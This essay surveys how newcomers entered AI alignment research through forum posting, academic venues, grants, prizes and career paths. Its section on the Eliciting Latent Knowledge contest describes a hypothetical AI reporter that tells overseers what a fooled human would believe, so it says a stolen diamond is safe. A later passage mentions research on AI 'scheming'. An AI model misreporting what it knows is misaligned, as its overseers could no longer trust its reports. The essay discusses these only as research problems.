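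In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues later tested this explanation by deleting parts of the network's calculation. Without the five circles, the network did no better than guessing. When they kept the five and deleted everything else of the same kind, it did slightly better than it had with nothing deleted. They found that the network had built the circle method gradually while still relying on memorised answers. Its scores on new sums jumped only at the end, as training removed what it had memorised. This matters for safety because large AI systems also seem to gain some abilities suddenly, and a measure of hidden progress might give warning.

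Nanda first submitted the post to arXiv as a PDF printout of the web page. The moderators rejected it, listing its content type as "Blog post". A commenter reported that one of the moderators had liked the analysis, and thought the layout was probably a large part of the problem. Nanda had been paying someone about $200 to typeset the post properly, but arXiv rejected that version too. He gave up for the time being and counted the experience as evidence against the claim that putting posts on arXiv was easy.

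He and four co-authors then rewrote the work as a paper and submitted it to arXiv on 12 January 2023. This time, arXiv posted it. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine-learning conferences, selected the paper for a talk and labelled it "top 25%".

Nanda was still unsure whether academic publication had been worth the trouble. In a later review posted under *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, he guessed publication accounted for less than half of the work's effect in drawing people into interpretability, and thought going viral on Twitter had mattered much more. But he said the writing, ideas and experiments had become much better and clearer, largely thanks to Lawrence Chan, who did almost all the work of meeting academic conventions. Some of the more interesting speculation ended up in an appendix. Few newcomers had a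 co-author like Chan, and without one Nanda might have stopped after the second rejection.

### Why researchers outside universities did not publish

David Krueger, an academic who works on AI safety, had several conversations with alignment researchers outside universities about why they did not submit papers to machine-learning conferences, the field's main peer-reviewed venues. In 2023 he posted a condensed version of these conversations on LessWrong. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, later summarised the researchers' reasons: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, did not know how to write such papers, and were too busy with things they would rather do.

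Krueger had told them that they could learn to write papers or hire someone to help, and that strangers might have useful expertise. He concluded that funders should pay only for work that outsiders could follow. He also offered a more cynical explanation for not publishing in the usual venues. Newcomers to the topic have to talk to the researcher, who becomes a gatekeeper, and more skilled competitors are less likely to arrive and make the researcher's work obsolete.

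One reader could not see how this worked, since anyone could read the Alignment Forum for free and many journals charged for access. Another thought people might be exaggerating the effort of academic publishing because they found it boring. Krueger replied that he was not necessarily accusing anyone of wanting to keep competitors out, but he thought their behaviour had that effect. He also thought more competition would push them to write more clearly.

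A researcher who applied neuroscience to alignment made a better case for staying out of academic publishing. The researcher argued that preparing work for a conference could halve the amount of research some people did, or change which problems they chose, and that academics who already worked on AI risk could carry the best ideas to their colleagues. The researcher had published no peer-reviewed papers on alignment, but read neuroscientists' papers closely and talked to their authors. The researcher estimated that far more neuroscientists knew the ideas as a result than if the same time had gone into writing papers.

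Someone replied that this researcher was unusually active and already had a doctorate, whereas people early in their careers found it hard to be taken seriously without a record that others could check. The same person also argued that authors undervalue publication because most of the benefit goes to other people. And authors whose work has never been refereed can easily believe they are making progress when a referee would quickly find that someone else had already done the work.

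The reply suggests different advice for beginners, though it does not refute the neuroscience researcher. An established researcher who skips journals loses some readers, and a beginner may also miss the chance to learn how much evidence strangers expect. One commenter had shown LessWrong articles to people who worked in machine learning. Some had never heard of the authors and assumed there was a reason for that. Others found so little mathematics or code that they could not tell whether an article was wrong.

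Several commenters defended the forum as a better way to do science. A neuroscientist who had moved to publishing on LessWrong called the delays of peer review insane and preferred public discussion to experts' private reports. The comments under Nanda's post support this preference. One reader argued that sudden changes like grokking were an artefact of a particular training method. In January 2023 the reader added a note to say that the argument was wrong, explained which assumption had failed and included a test. Under journal review, outsiders would probably never have seen the objection or its withdrawal.

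This kind of openness helps people who already read the forum but does little for machine-learning researchers who have never heard of it, and Krueger was mainly concerned with that second group.

### Reinventing known methods

Academics also complained that alignment researchers did not read enough of other people's work. Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel (2025), in *Proceedings of ILIAD*, reported that some academics found alignment research sloppy, overconfident and prone to reinventing other fields' findings. According to an article in Transformer, natural language processing researchers made similar complaints about the many newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, who often ignored mainstream venues and rediscovered existing methods. The article gives no example of a reinvented method, so it is hard to tell how often this happened.

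A commenter on Krueger's post gave the more specific example of "semiotic physics", which some LessWrong users were discussing. The commenter took this to mean applying the mathematics of complex systems to language models, and thought the subject was important, but said its supporters wrote as if nobody had had the idea before.

In their defence, alignment researchers could point to how academics had treated them. Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics had dismissed the field as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared academics' suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion. Some alignment researchers also considered academia slow, too attached to credentials and unwilling to face the hardest problems. Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel saw substantial truth in many of the criticisms on both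 sides.

Academics' dismissiveness explains well why people stopped sending them papers, but it is a much weaker excuse for not reading academics' papers. Reading them takes only time, and it would save some of the time that people spend rediscovering what those papers already contain.

Reputation made the problem worse in both directions. Krueger had written that established academics sometimes concluded that people on LessWrong knew too little to recognize their own ignorance. Transformer blamed this partly on unsupported claims associated with the site, such as that AI systems will be "rational agents". But LessWrong's users disagreed about that claim, and Shah had argued against a version of it in *Value Learning*, which the Alignment Forum recommended to every beginner. An academic who judged the site by its best-known claims could easily miss that disagreement.

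### Trust, shared beliefs and speed

In 2024 Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues published *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* in the online journal *First Monday*. They examined how people concerned about AI risk form what they called an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They studied the group's web forums, career advice, forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. According to a notice from CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, they argued that these activities reinforce one another and that members carry the group's ideas into companies, universities and policy organisations.

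Ahmed and colleagues opened with an imaginary computer science student who cares about the ethics of AI. The student joins a reading group, finds the forums, chooses a career to reduce AI risk and takes a job building language models. In the evenings, the student reads safety research on the forums. The student realises only later how much one community has shaped these choices. Many newcomers who learned alignment on LessWrong would have recognised at least part of this story.

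*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) calls the study an ethnography and highlights its findings that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation and that members may come to think too much alike. As a remedy, it proposes turning the habit of sharing ideas on forums into a duty to publish research materials, so that outsiders can check and challenge the work.

The forums already met part of this demand, since anyone could read the arguments and, on LessWrong, reply to them. Reputation still influenced who got a hearing, as the PhD student who complained about membership in 2021 had found. But Ahmed and colleagues set out to describe one community in detail and did not study others in depth, so their work cannot show that alignment researchers relied on trust more than physicists or economists do, or that they agreed with one another more. When someone shared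 the paper's abstract and introduction on LessWrong, one reader said it described what the authors had done but that the main takeaway was hard to find.

Transformer made a broader charge of insularity, mostly about the companies and nonprofits of the mid-2020s. Many researchers and funders lived in the same few cities and were friends, colleagues or partners. One grant-maker, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), had given more than $205 million for work on transformative AI since January 2024. The article disclosed that Coefficient Giving was also Transformer's main funder. Transformer argued that people in a group this close-knit might mistake agreement for truth, and that a few popular ideas could take up most of the field's effort. Dan Hendrycks, for example, thought the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability was misguided and blamed it on the views of Anthropic's leaders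 and associated grant-makers.

The article also cited researchers who feared that studies of "scheming", where AI systems secretly pursue their own goals, were repeating the mistakes of scientists who had tried to teach apes language about 50 years earlier. A small group that already expects a result may read too much into ambiguous behaviour. The critics wanted better evidence because they took the risk of scheming seriously.

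The people Transformer interviewed mostly defended insularity on the grounds that it was faster. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in other fields. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was hiring for a new team, found it much easier to take on people he knew than to vet strangers from the internet. Peer review in computer science was also often poor, because referees were unpaid and overworked and some had ChatGPT do their reviews.

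Speed is a good reason to post first, but researchers can still submit a paper afterwards, as Nanda did. Speed justifies hiring friends less well than it justifies avoiding journals, since someone who saves time by considering only people they know may never find out whom they missed. The forums had an advantage over the companies here, because a newcomer with no connections could publish a criticism of anyone's research on LessWrong without asking that researcher's employer for permission. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched the company's papers for anything unflattering, which discouraged people from starting some projects.

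### New venues in 2025 and 2026

By 2025, academic computer scientists had become much more interested in AI safety, and Saphra called it a "super, super hot topic". AAAI (2025), a long-established general AI conference, invited papers for a special track on alignment. Researchers could also talk at regular meetings without publishing anything, such as the *London Alignment Workshop* (2026), which followed earlier workshops in San Diego, Singapore, Vienna and elsewhere.

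Applied work on language models or interpretability now fitted fairly easily into machine-learning conferences, but theoretical work still had no obvious academic venue, much as Kirchner and colleagues had found in 2022. To give it one, a group of researchers held a conference called ILIAD in Berkeley in 2024, which about 120 people attended, and then published some of the work presented there.

The first issue contained nine papers and took more than eight months. Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel called this silly and thought two months should be the limit. They had asked everyone who submitted a paper to review two others chosen at random, so people often had to judge work outside their expertise. The organisers found it harder than expected to apply one standard to all the papers, and the work was a burden on top of their main jobs. They were still pleased with the number and quality of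 submissions. For the next issue they promised to accept posts in the forum's own format and to typeset them after acceptance, which would remove some of the work that had made conversion to arXiv slow. ILIAD (2026) then announced a third, five-day conference.

The experiment led to the journal that Riedel and MacKinlay were planning in early 2026. *An Alignment Journal Features and Policies* explains that they chose a journal over a conference so that authors would not have to wait for a yearly deadline, and to attract reviewers from neighbouring disciplines as well as the alignment community. Submitted papers would be visible to everyone, and any researcher could volunteer to review one. If outsiders do volunteer, this could help with Shah's worry that reviewers from the authors' own community would miss the same errors as the authors.

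In September 2026 the Alignment Journal began inviting selected authors to submit papers, and it planned to open submissions to everyone in October. Its eight senior editors included professors at MIT, Stanford and University College London and people from independent alignment groups, and Christiano was an adviser. Most of its money came from a philanthropic fund for AI safety, so it brought in new people to judge research without making the field less dependent on the same kind of donor.

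The editors wanted claims that would still matter if a particular AI model, dataset or test disappeared. They welcomed negative results, including refutations of published work and failed attempts to make an idea precise, if the authors could explain the failure. They would also consider papers explaining or combining existing research, which gave skilled distillers a possible route to formal publication. But they planned to reject interpretability papers that only reported findings from inside a model and made no formal claim about what such findings can establish, a rule that might well have excluded Nanda's original post.

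The journal also required every paper to be on arXiv or a similar archive before submission. It allowed exceptions for types of paper that the archive did not accept, so an author whose paper arXiv had rejected as a blog post could still submit it, with a note to the editor explaining why it was not on arXiv.

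## Whether posting led to grants, prizes and jobs

Forum posts and papers seldom earned their authors money, so newcomers who wanted to keep doing research needed a grant or a job. Nobody seems to have tracked new LessWrong authors from their first posts to find out how many got either. Most of the evidence comes from people who had already succeeded and from the reports of a fund that supported some of them.

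### What people in the field said had influenced them

In the autumn of 2020, Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, surveyed people who did "longtermist" work or might go on to do it. Such work aims to improve the far future, and in practice it mostly meant reducing the risks from advanced AI, preventing pandemics, or bringing more people into longtermist work.

Open Philanthropy ran the survey by invitation, asking well-connected advisers in each field to recommend people whose careers looked especially valuable and who had come to notice since mid-2017. As a rough test, advisers should have been willing to give up a $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation to keep the person they recommended from being barred from the field. Some advisers worked for organisations that the survey asked about, which could have introduced bias. Of the 242 people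 invited, 217 replied. Each received $200, or had it sent to a charity, for answering questions that probably took about three hours.

*Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose, 2021) reported that 39% of respondents had a doctorate or were working on one, and 61% had studied at one of the world's top 15 universities, so they were not typical beginners. Only some of them worked on AI.

Eli Rose, who wrote up the results, read each person's account of how they first came across effective altruism or related ideas, such as rationality and the risk of human extinction. The most common answer was a friend, partner or relative. Another person played at least some part in 79 of the 217 cases, or 36%. Open Philanthropy found that LessWrong had introduced a somewhat larger share of these respondents than of those in a much bigger survey of the effective altruism movement that year. But the median respondent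 first came across the ideas in 2015, three years before the Alignment Forum opened, so many of those who came through LessWrong must have known the old version of the site.

Open Philanthropy also asked how much 34 organisations, writings and meeting places had helped or hindered each person. An influence got 1 point if it had helped slightly, 3 if it had helped, and 10 if it had helped a lot. Respondents could choose "helped a lot" at most three times. Hindrances scored −1, −3 or −10. If someone ticked more than one answer for the same influence, its score was the average, so a site that had "helped" but also "slightly hindered" them got (3 − 1) / 2 = 1 point. Open Philanthropy usually gave more weight to people whose careers it expected to do more good, though it considered these estimates very uncertain.

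No influence received more than a tenth of the points. LessWrong was in a second tier with OpenAI and the Center for Applied Rationality, which ran workshops on clear thinking. According to Open Philanthropy, these three did as well as the leaders on some measures and much worse on others. Yudkowsky's writing was in the top tier, and respondents were told to credit it separately even though much of it was on LessWrong. Organisations and writings associated with the rationality community also drew negative reactions more often than the rest.

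The survey is weak evidence about posting, because someone who had only read LessWrong could give it as many points as a regular author could. The survey also provides little information about the people LessWrong put off. In *Introduction & Takeaways*, Rose called the results "primarily data about success stories", since anyone these communities had driven away completely would not have been invited. Rose thought most of the recorded effects had happened between 2015 and 2018.

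A second survey, in 2023, mainly captured effects from 2020 to 2022. Asya Bergal, who works for the same grant-maker, published some of the results in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026). Respondents listed the four things that had mattered most to their careers and could name anything, including a partner or natural curiosity. In another part of the survey, they went through a list of named influences and picked their top four. Lightcone Infrastructure's *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, a late-2024 fundraising appeal, gives those results, rounded to the nearest five.

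| Influence | People who named it without a list (of 329) | People who picked it from a list |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 90 |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 125 |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 70 |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 45 |
| Open Philanthropy | 14 | 60 |
| LessWrong, apart from Yudkowsky | 12 | 40 |

More than three times as many people chose LessWrong when they saw it on a list as named it unprompted, while the number for university groups hardly changed. Some increase is natural, because partners and curiosity were not on the list and so took up none of the four places. A list may also remind people of things they had forgotten, or lead them to pick whatever they like. The figure for Open Philanthropy rose even more steeply, and respondents knew who was running the survey. I therefore trust the unprompted answers more as a measure of what stood out in people's lives,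 though they probably miss the small effects of a website someone read every week.

Wentworth met new people from time to time, and said he would not be surprised if most of those who entered alignment between April 2022 and April 2023 had done so mainly because of one LessWrong post. In that post, Yudkowsky announced that MIRI expected to fail and would try to do so with dignity. In the 2023 survey, only 37 of 329 people named any of Yudkowsky's writing without being shown a list. This does not quite contradict Wentworth's impression, because the survey included people outside alignment and probably few who had entered so recently. But the newcomers who sought him out were also more likely than most to read LessWrong.

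Lightcone Infrastructure argued that LessWrong was cheap for what it achieved. It published a table from the 2020 survey in which each weighted point cost about $46 for LessWrong, $88 for 80,000 Hours and $273 for the Center for Applied Rationality. These figures matter more to donors than to newcomers, and they leave out the large amount of mostly unpaid work by LessWrong's writers.

LessWrong may also have become less important as a first introduction. *EA Survey 2022* found that fewer people were discovering effective altruism through the site, and more through university groups, friends and podcasts. Someone who first heard about AI risk from a friend could still learn the details on LessWrong.

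### Grants for people who wrote in public

The Long-Term Future Fund, which pays for work on risks to humanity's future, gave grants to individuals as well as organisations. Its reports are better evidence about posting than the surveys are, because the grantmakers wrote down their reasons.

EA Funds (2019), the organisation that houses the Fund, explained in one grant report that a researcher had been posting ideas very actively on the Alignment Forum and that several leading researchers had replied in detail and with approval. This was "one of the main reasons" for the grant, along with strong recommendations from people in the field.

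Several other authors from the two sites appear in Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2020* (2020) and Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021).

| Report | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2020 | Vanessa Kosoy | $100,000 | A mathematical theory of general AI and how to align it |
| November 2020 | Richard Ngo | Up to $150,000 | A PhD comparing the development of human intelligence and general AI |
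| May 2021 | Adam Shimi | $60,000 | A year of independent alignment research |
| May 2021 | John Wentworth | $35,000 | Tools to test a hypothesis about abstraction |
| May 2021 | Alex Turner | $30,000 | A formal account of how AI can avoid side effects |
| May 2021 | Daniel Filan | $5,280 | Technical help with a podcast |

Shimi's grant is the clearest example of how the Fund used forum posts. He had finished a PhD on distributed computing in 2020 and then written several posts on the Alignment Forum. Adam Gleave, the fund manager who wrote up the grant, particularly liked Shimi's review of earlier work on what it means for a system to have goals. Gleave called it a good example of distillation, which he thought universities and company labs rewarded too little.

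The posts were not enough by themselves. Gleave set a fairly high bar for long independent projects because he thought it hard to be productive alone. He was more confident about Shimi because Shimi already had research experience, was getting advice from Evan Hubinger of MIRI for about an hour a week, and was looking for a permanent position but had struggled to find one during the pandemic. But other researchers had cited Shimi's work on distributed computing only six times. Gleave did not know that subject well enough to judge the papers, so he relied mainly on the newer writing about AI. Hubinger was also helping the Fund choose grants at the time, but took no part in the vote or final discussion on this one.

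Posting helped Shimi fairly directly, by giving a funder something recent to read in a field where he had no other record. It helped partly because someone at the Fund knew how to judge what he had written.

The Long-Term Future Fund thought even more highly of Wentworth. Four of its six managers gave his application the highest possible score, one gave it a lower score and one did not score it. The Fund credited him with a great deal of good work that had influenced leading safety researchers. He published mainly on the forums, so he probably could not have built that reputation without them.

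Forum authors also had an advantage in who read their applications. Habryka, who ran LessWrong, was one of the Fund's managers and estimated that he spent 10–20% of his time on Fund work over about five years. Bergal was also writing for the *Alignment Newsletter* when she became a manager in 2020 (Long-Term Future Fund, *September 2020*, 2020). These managers could recognise good alignment research that a general science funder might have missed. An equally able applicant who had published elsewhere, or whose work the managers found hard to follow, may have had to explain more.

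The Fund also paid for research outside the forums. Its largest grant in the May 2021 report, $250,000, went to Amon Elders for a PhD in computer science with a focus on AI safety. It also granted up to $200,000 to Krueger's new laboratory at Cambridge, although it expected another funder to reimburse up to $120,000 of that. Gleave hoped that academic laboratories would recruit able students with no connection to effective altruism.

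More money was becoming available. The Fund gave $394,200 to 12 recipients in September 2020 and about $1.65 million to 27 in its spring 2021 round. In July 2021 it gave $982,469 to 18 more (*July 2021*, Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021). Those totals include grants for work on pandemics, forecasting and law. The Fund also stopped holding separate rounds and began accepting applications at any time, so an author with a successful post no longer had to wait for the next round to apply.

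Even so, a beginner cannot work out from a few named grants how likely posting was to lead to one. Ten funded authors would be an excellent result for 20 applicants but a poor one for 1,000, and the Fund's reports do not list rejected applicants. From July 2021 recipients could also opt out of a public report, which makes later grants harder to count.

Few beginners seem to have been thinking about grants. In a survey of people interested in the AGI Safety Fundamentals course, which its organisers announced on LessWrong, only 2 of 61 respondents said they would look for funding afterwards (*Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights*). Most planned to look for a job, internship or fellowship.

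### The Eliciting Latent Knowledge contest

People could also earn money from an idea by entering a contest, which did not require a long record of posts. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) published its report on eliciting latent knowledge in December 2021, and early in 2022 it offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for new approaches.

ARC's main example was an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what the security cameras will show after each action it might take. If a thief steals the diamond and puts a convincing photograph of it in front of the camera, the video still looks fine to a person, but the system may have inferred the theft in order to predict the video. Its owners want a true answer when they ask whether the diamond is still there.

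They could train an extra part of the system, called the reporter, on questions that people can already answer. But two very different reporters would do equally well in that training:

- One looks at what the system knows and translates it into an honest answer.
- The other works out what a person watching the video would believe, and says that.

The two reporters disagree only when the video fools people, and in those cases people can't provide correct training answers. The second reporter's answer would be that the diamond was safe.

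An entry had to describe a training method that would produce the honest reporter. ARC's researchers then looked for a counterexample, a conceivable situation in which the method would instead produce the reporter that imitates a person. They wanted a method that would work even in the worst case they could think of, so arguing that it would usually work was not enough. One natural idea is to reward short or simple reporters, in the hope that translating the system's knowledge is simpler than imitating a person. The obvious counterexample is a system whose knowledge is so unlike human concepts that translating it is harder.

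ARC received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. About 28% of the proposals won money, a high rate for a contest on an unsolved problem. None won the full $50,000. ARC paid for promising ideas and useful failures, which suited newcomers better than a single prize for a solution would have.

ARC does not appear to have published how many winners it or anyone else later hired. The contest helped bring at least one of the report's later reviewers into the field, but for most winners a prize is evidence only that they had an interesting idea in early 2022.

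### What an earlier prize had found

People on LessWrong had already argued about whether prizes brought in anyone new. There were 16 awards over four rounds of the AI Alignment Prize, which ended in early 2019. A member of the LessWrong team looked through the winners and could not find one with a full-time occupation outside alignment. As far as this person could tell, every winner either already worked on alignment or had financial support that gave them time for it.

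Turner, one of the winners, was a partial exception. He developed his entry, a method for stopping AI systems from causing unwanted side effects, in his spare time while taking courses and doing research on the design of molecules. He estimated that he spent 5 to 10 hours a week on it for a few months. A second essay took about 13 hours, including five spent making it look nice. During term he had no research funding and worked as a teaching assistant. Three years later, the Long-Term Future Fund gave him $30,000 to work on side effects.

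The prize also seems to have affected Kosoy, who was usually reluctant to publish anything without a substantial theorem. Kosoy said that without the prize, an essay setting out a research agenda would probably have come much later or not at all. The Long-Term Future Fund made its $100,000 grant for work based on that agenda. The prize was not the only reason for the grant, but it probably helped get the plan into a form that a funder could read.

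The last round of the prize had about 30 fewer entries than the first, and several readers said they had stopped considering entering because the winners seemed so much more experienced. One entrant felt the same by the second round and would probably have quit if the prize had been the only reason to continue. An organiser concluded that beginners needed small, steady rewards instead of a high-stakes competition, and that paying people to study or mentor might work better. Others doubted that money would produce many more mentors, because most people who could mentor were already doing so or had no time.

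### How some careers developed

Individual histories show how many other steps could come between first visiting LessWrong and getting a paid job. Nonlinear, which interviewed AI safety researchers about their careers, warned readers that its sample was biased. Bergal also said she chose her examples partly because the people had done well.

Nanda found LessWrong after reading Yudkowsky's fan fiction *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* at 14. He later attended a summer programme and joined the effective altruism group at Cambridge, but still expected to work in finance. An adviser at 80,000 Hours told him to find out more instead of trying to be certain, and put him in touch with people working on alignment. After graduating in 2020, he nearly accepted a job at a trading firm, but instead spent a year on internships at the Future of Humanity Institute, DeepMind and CHAI. Anthropic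 then hired him. His grokking post made him much better known, but it appeared after he had left Anthropic, so it could not have helped him get his first job in the field. He now works at Google DeepMind.

Marius Hobbhahn's route into alignment research began offline in 2015, when somebody gave him Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* during his first week at university. He studied machine learning to prepare for work on AI safety. In 2022 the Long-Term Future Fund paid for him to do research alongside his PhD. The ARM Fund, a later fund with the same grantmaking team, lists this as a nine-month stipend for independent work. Hobbhahn told Bergal that the grant eased his worries about money and a stable career, and that he was encouraged to know someone was willing to bet on him. He paused his PhD, joined MATS in early 2023 and then founded Apollo Research, which he said would not exist without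 MATS.

Ryan Kidd had read LessWrong at school too, but he did not expect advanced AI soon until he came across the idea again through effective altruism in about 2020. He took the AGI Safety Fundamentals course and applied unsuccessfully to two research institutes. He then joined the pilot of MATS, where Wentworth mentored him, and sent one of the organisers a private document on how to improve the programme. The document led them to invite him to help run it, and he has been one of its leaders since late 2022. When Bergal asked what had mattered most, Kidd put his university group first and Yudkowsky's fan fiction, which had led him to LessWrong, fourth.

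Gabriel Wu came second in the 2022 distillation contest as a student at Harvard and later joined OpenAI's alignment staff, but the account Bergal published does not mention the contest. In that account, Wu gave much of the credit to other students in Harvard's AI safety group, who had believed in him and kept pushing him to apply for things. Before joining OpenAI, he did a bootcamp, interned at Redwood Research and worked with ARC.

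Shimi is the clearest case of someone whose public writing helped them get funding. After a PhD in another subject, he posted on the forum in 2020, received a grant in April 2021, and later worked at the AI safety company Conjecture. Even he didn't rely on his posts alone, since he also had the doctorate and a mentor at MIRI.

Accounts by people who left are much harder to find. Rachel Weinberg took a semester off university to study AI safety, decided against research and worked as a web developer for a while. Weinberg later founded The Curve, a conference that brings together people who disagree about AI, so even this example comes from someone who stayed close to the field. Someone who posted on LessWrong for a year, got no replies and went back to an ordinary job would have had little reason to write about it or be asked about it.

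Habryka did not think reading and posting were usually enough. He estimated that it took three or four years to go from first reading LessWrong to making a real intellectual contribution there, including a lot of time talking to people in person. Users had told his team in interviews that they most needed collaborators and detailed feedback, and he had concluded that new website features could do little to provide either. This was one of his reasons for opening a campus in Berkeley. He was raising money for the campus when he made the estimate, but his view fits the histories above, in which almost everyone met someone who encouraged, taught or hired them.

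By late 2025 jobs had become harder to get. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leaders and funders, and reported on the EA Forum that organisations had too few senior researchers to supervise junior ones, so they had become extremely selective and were turning away promising candidates. AI was also taking over some of the simpler work, which raised the standard for new researchers.
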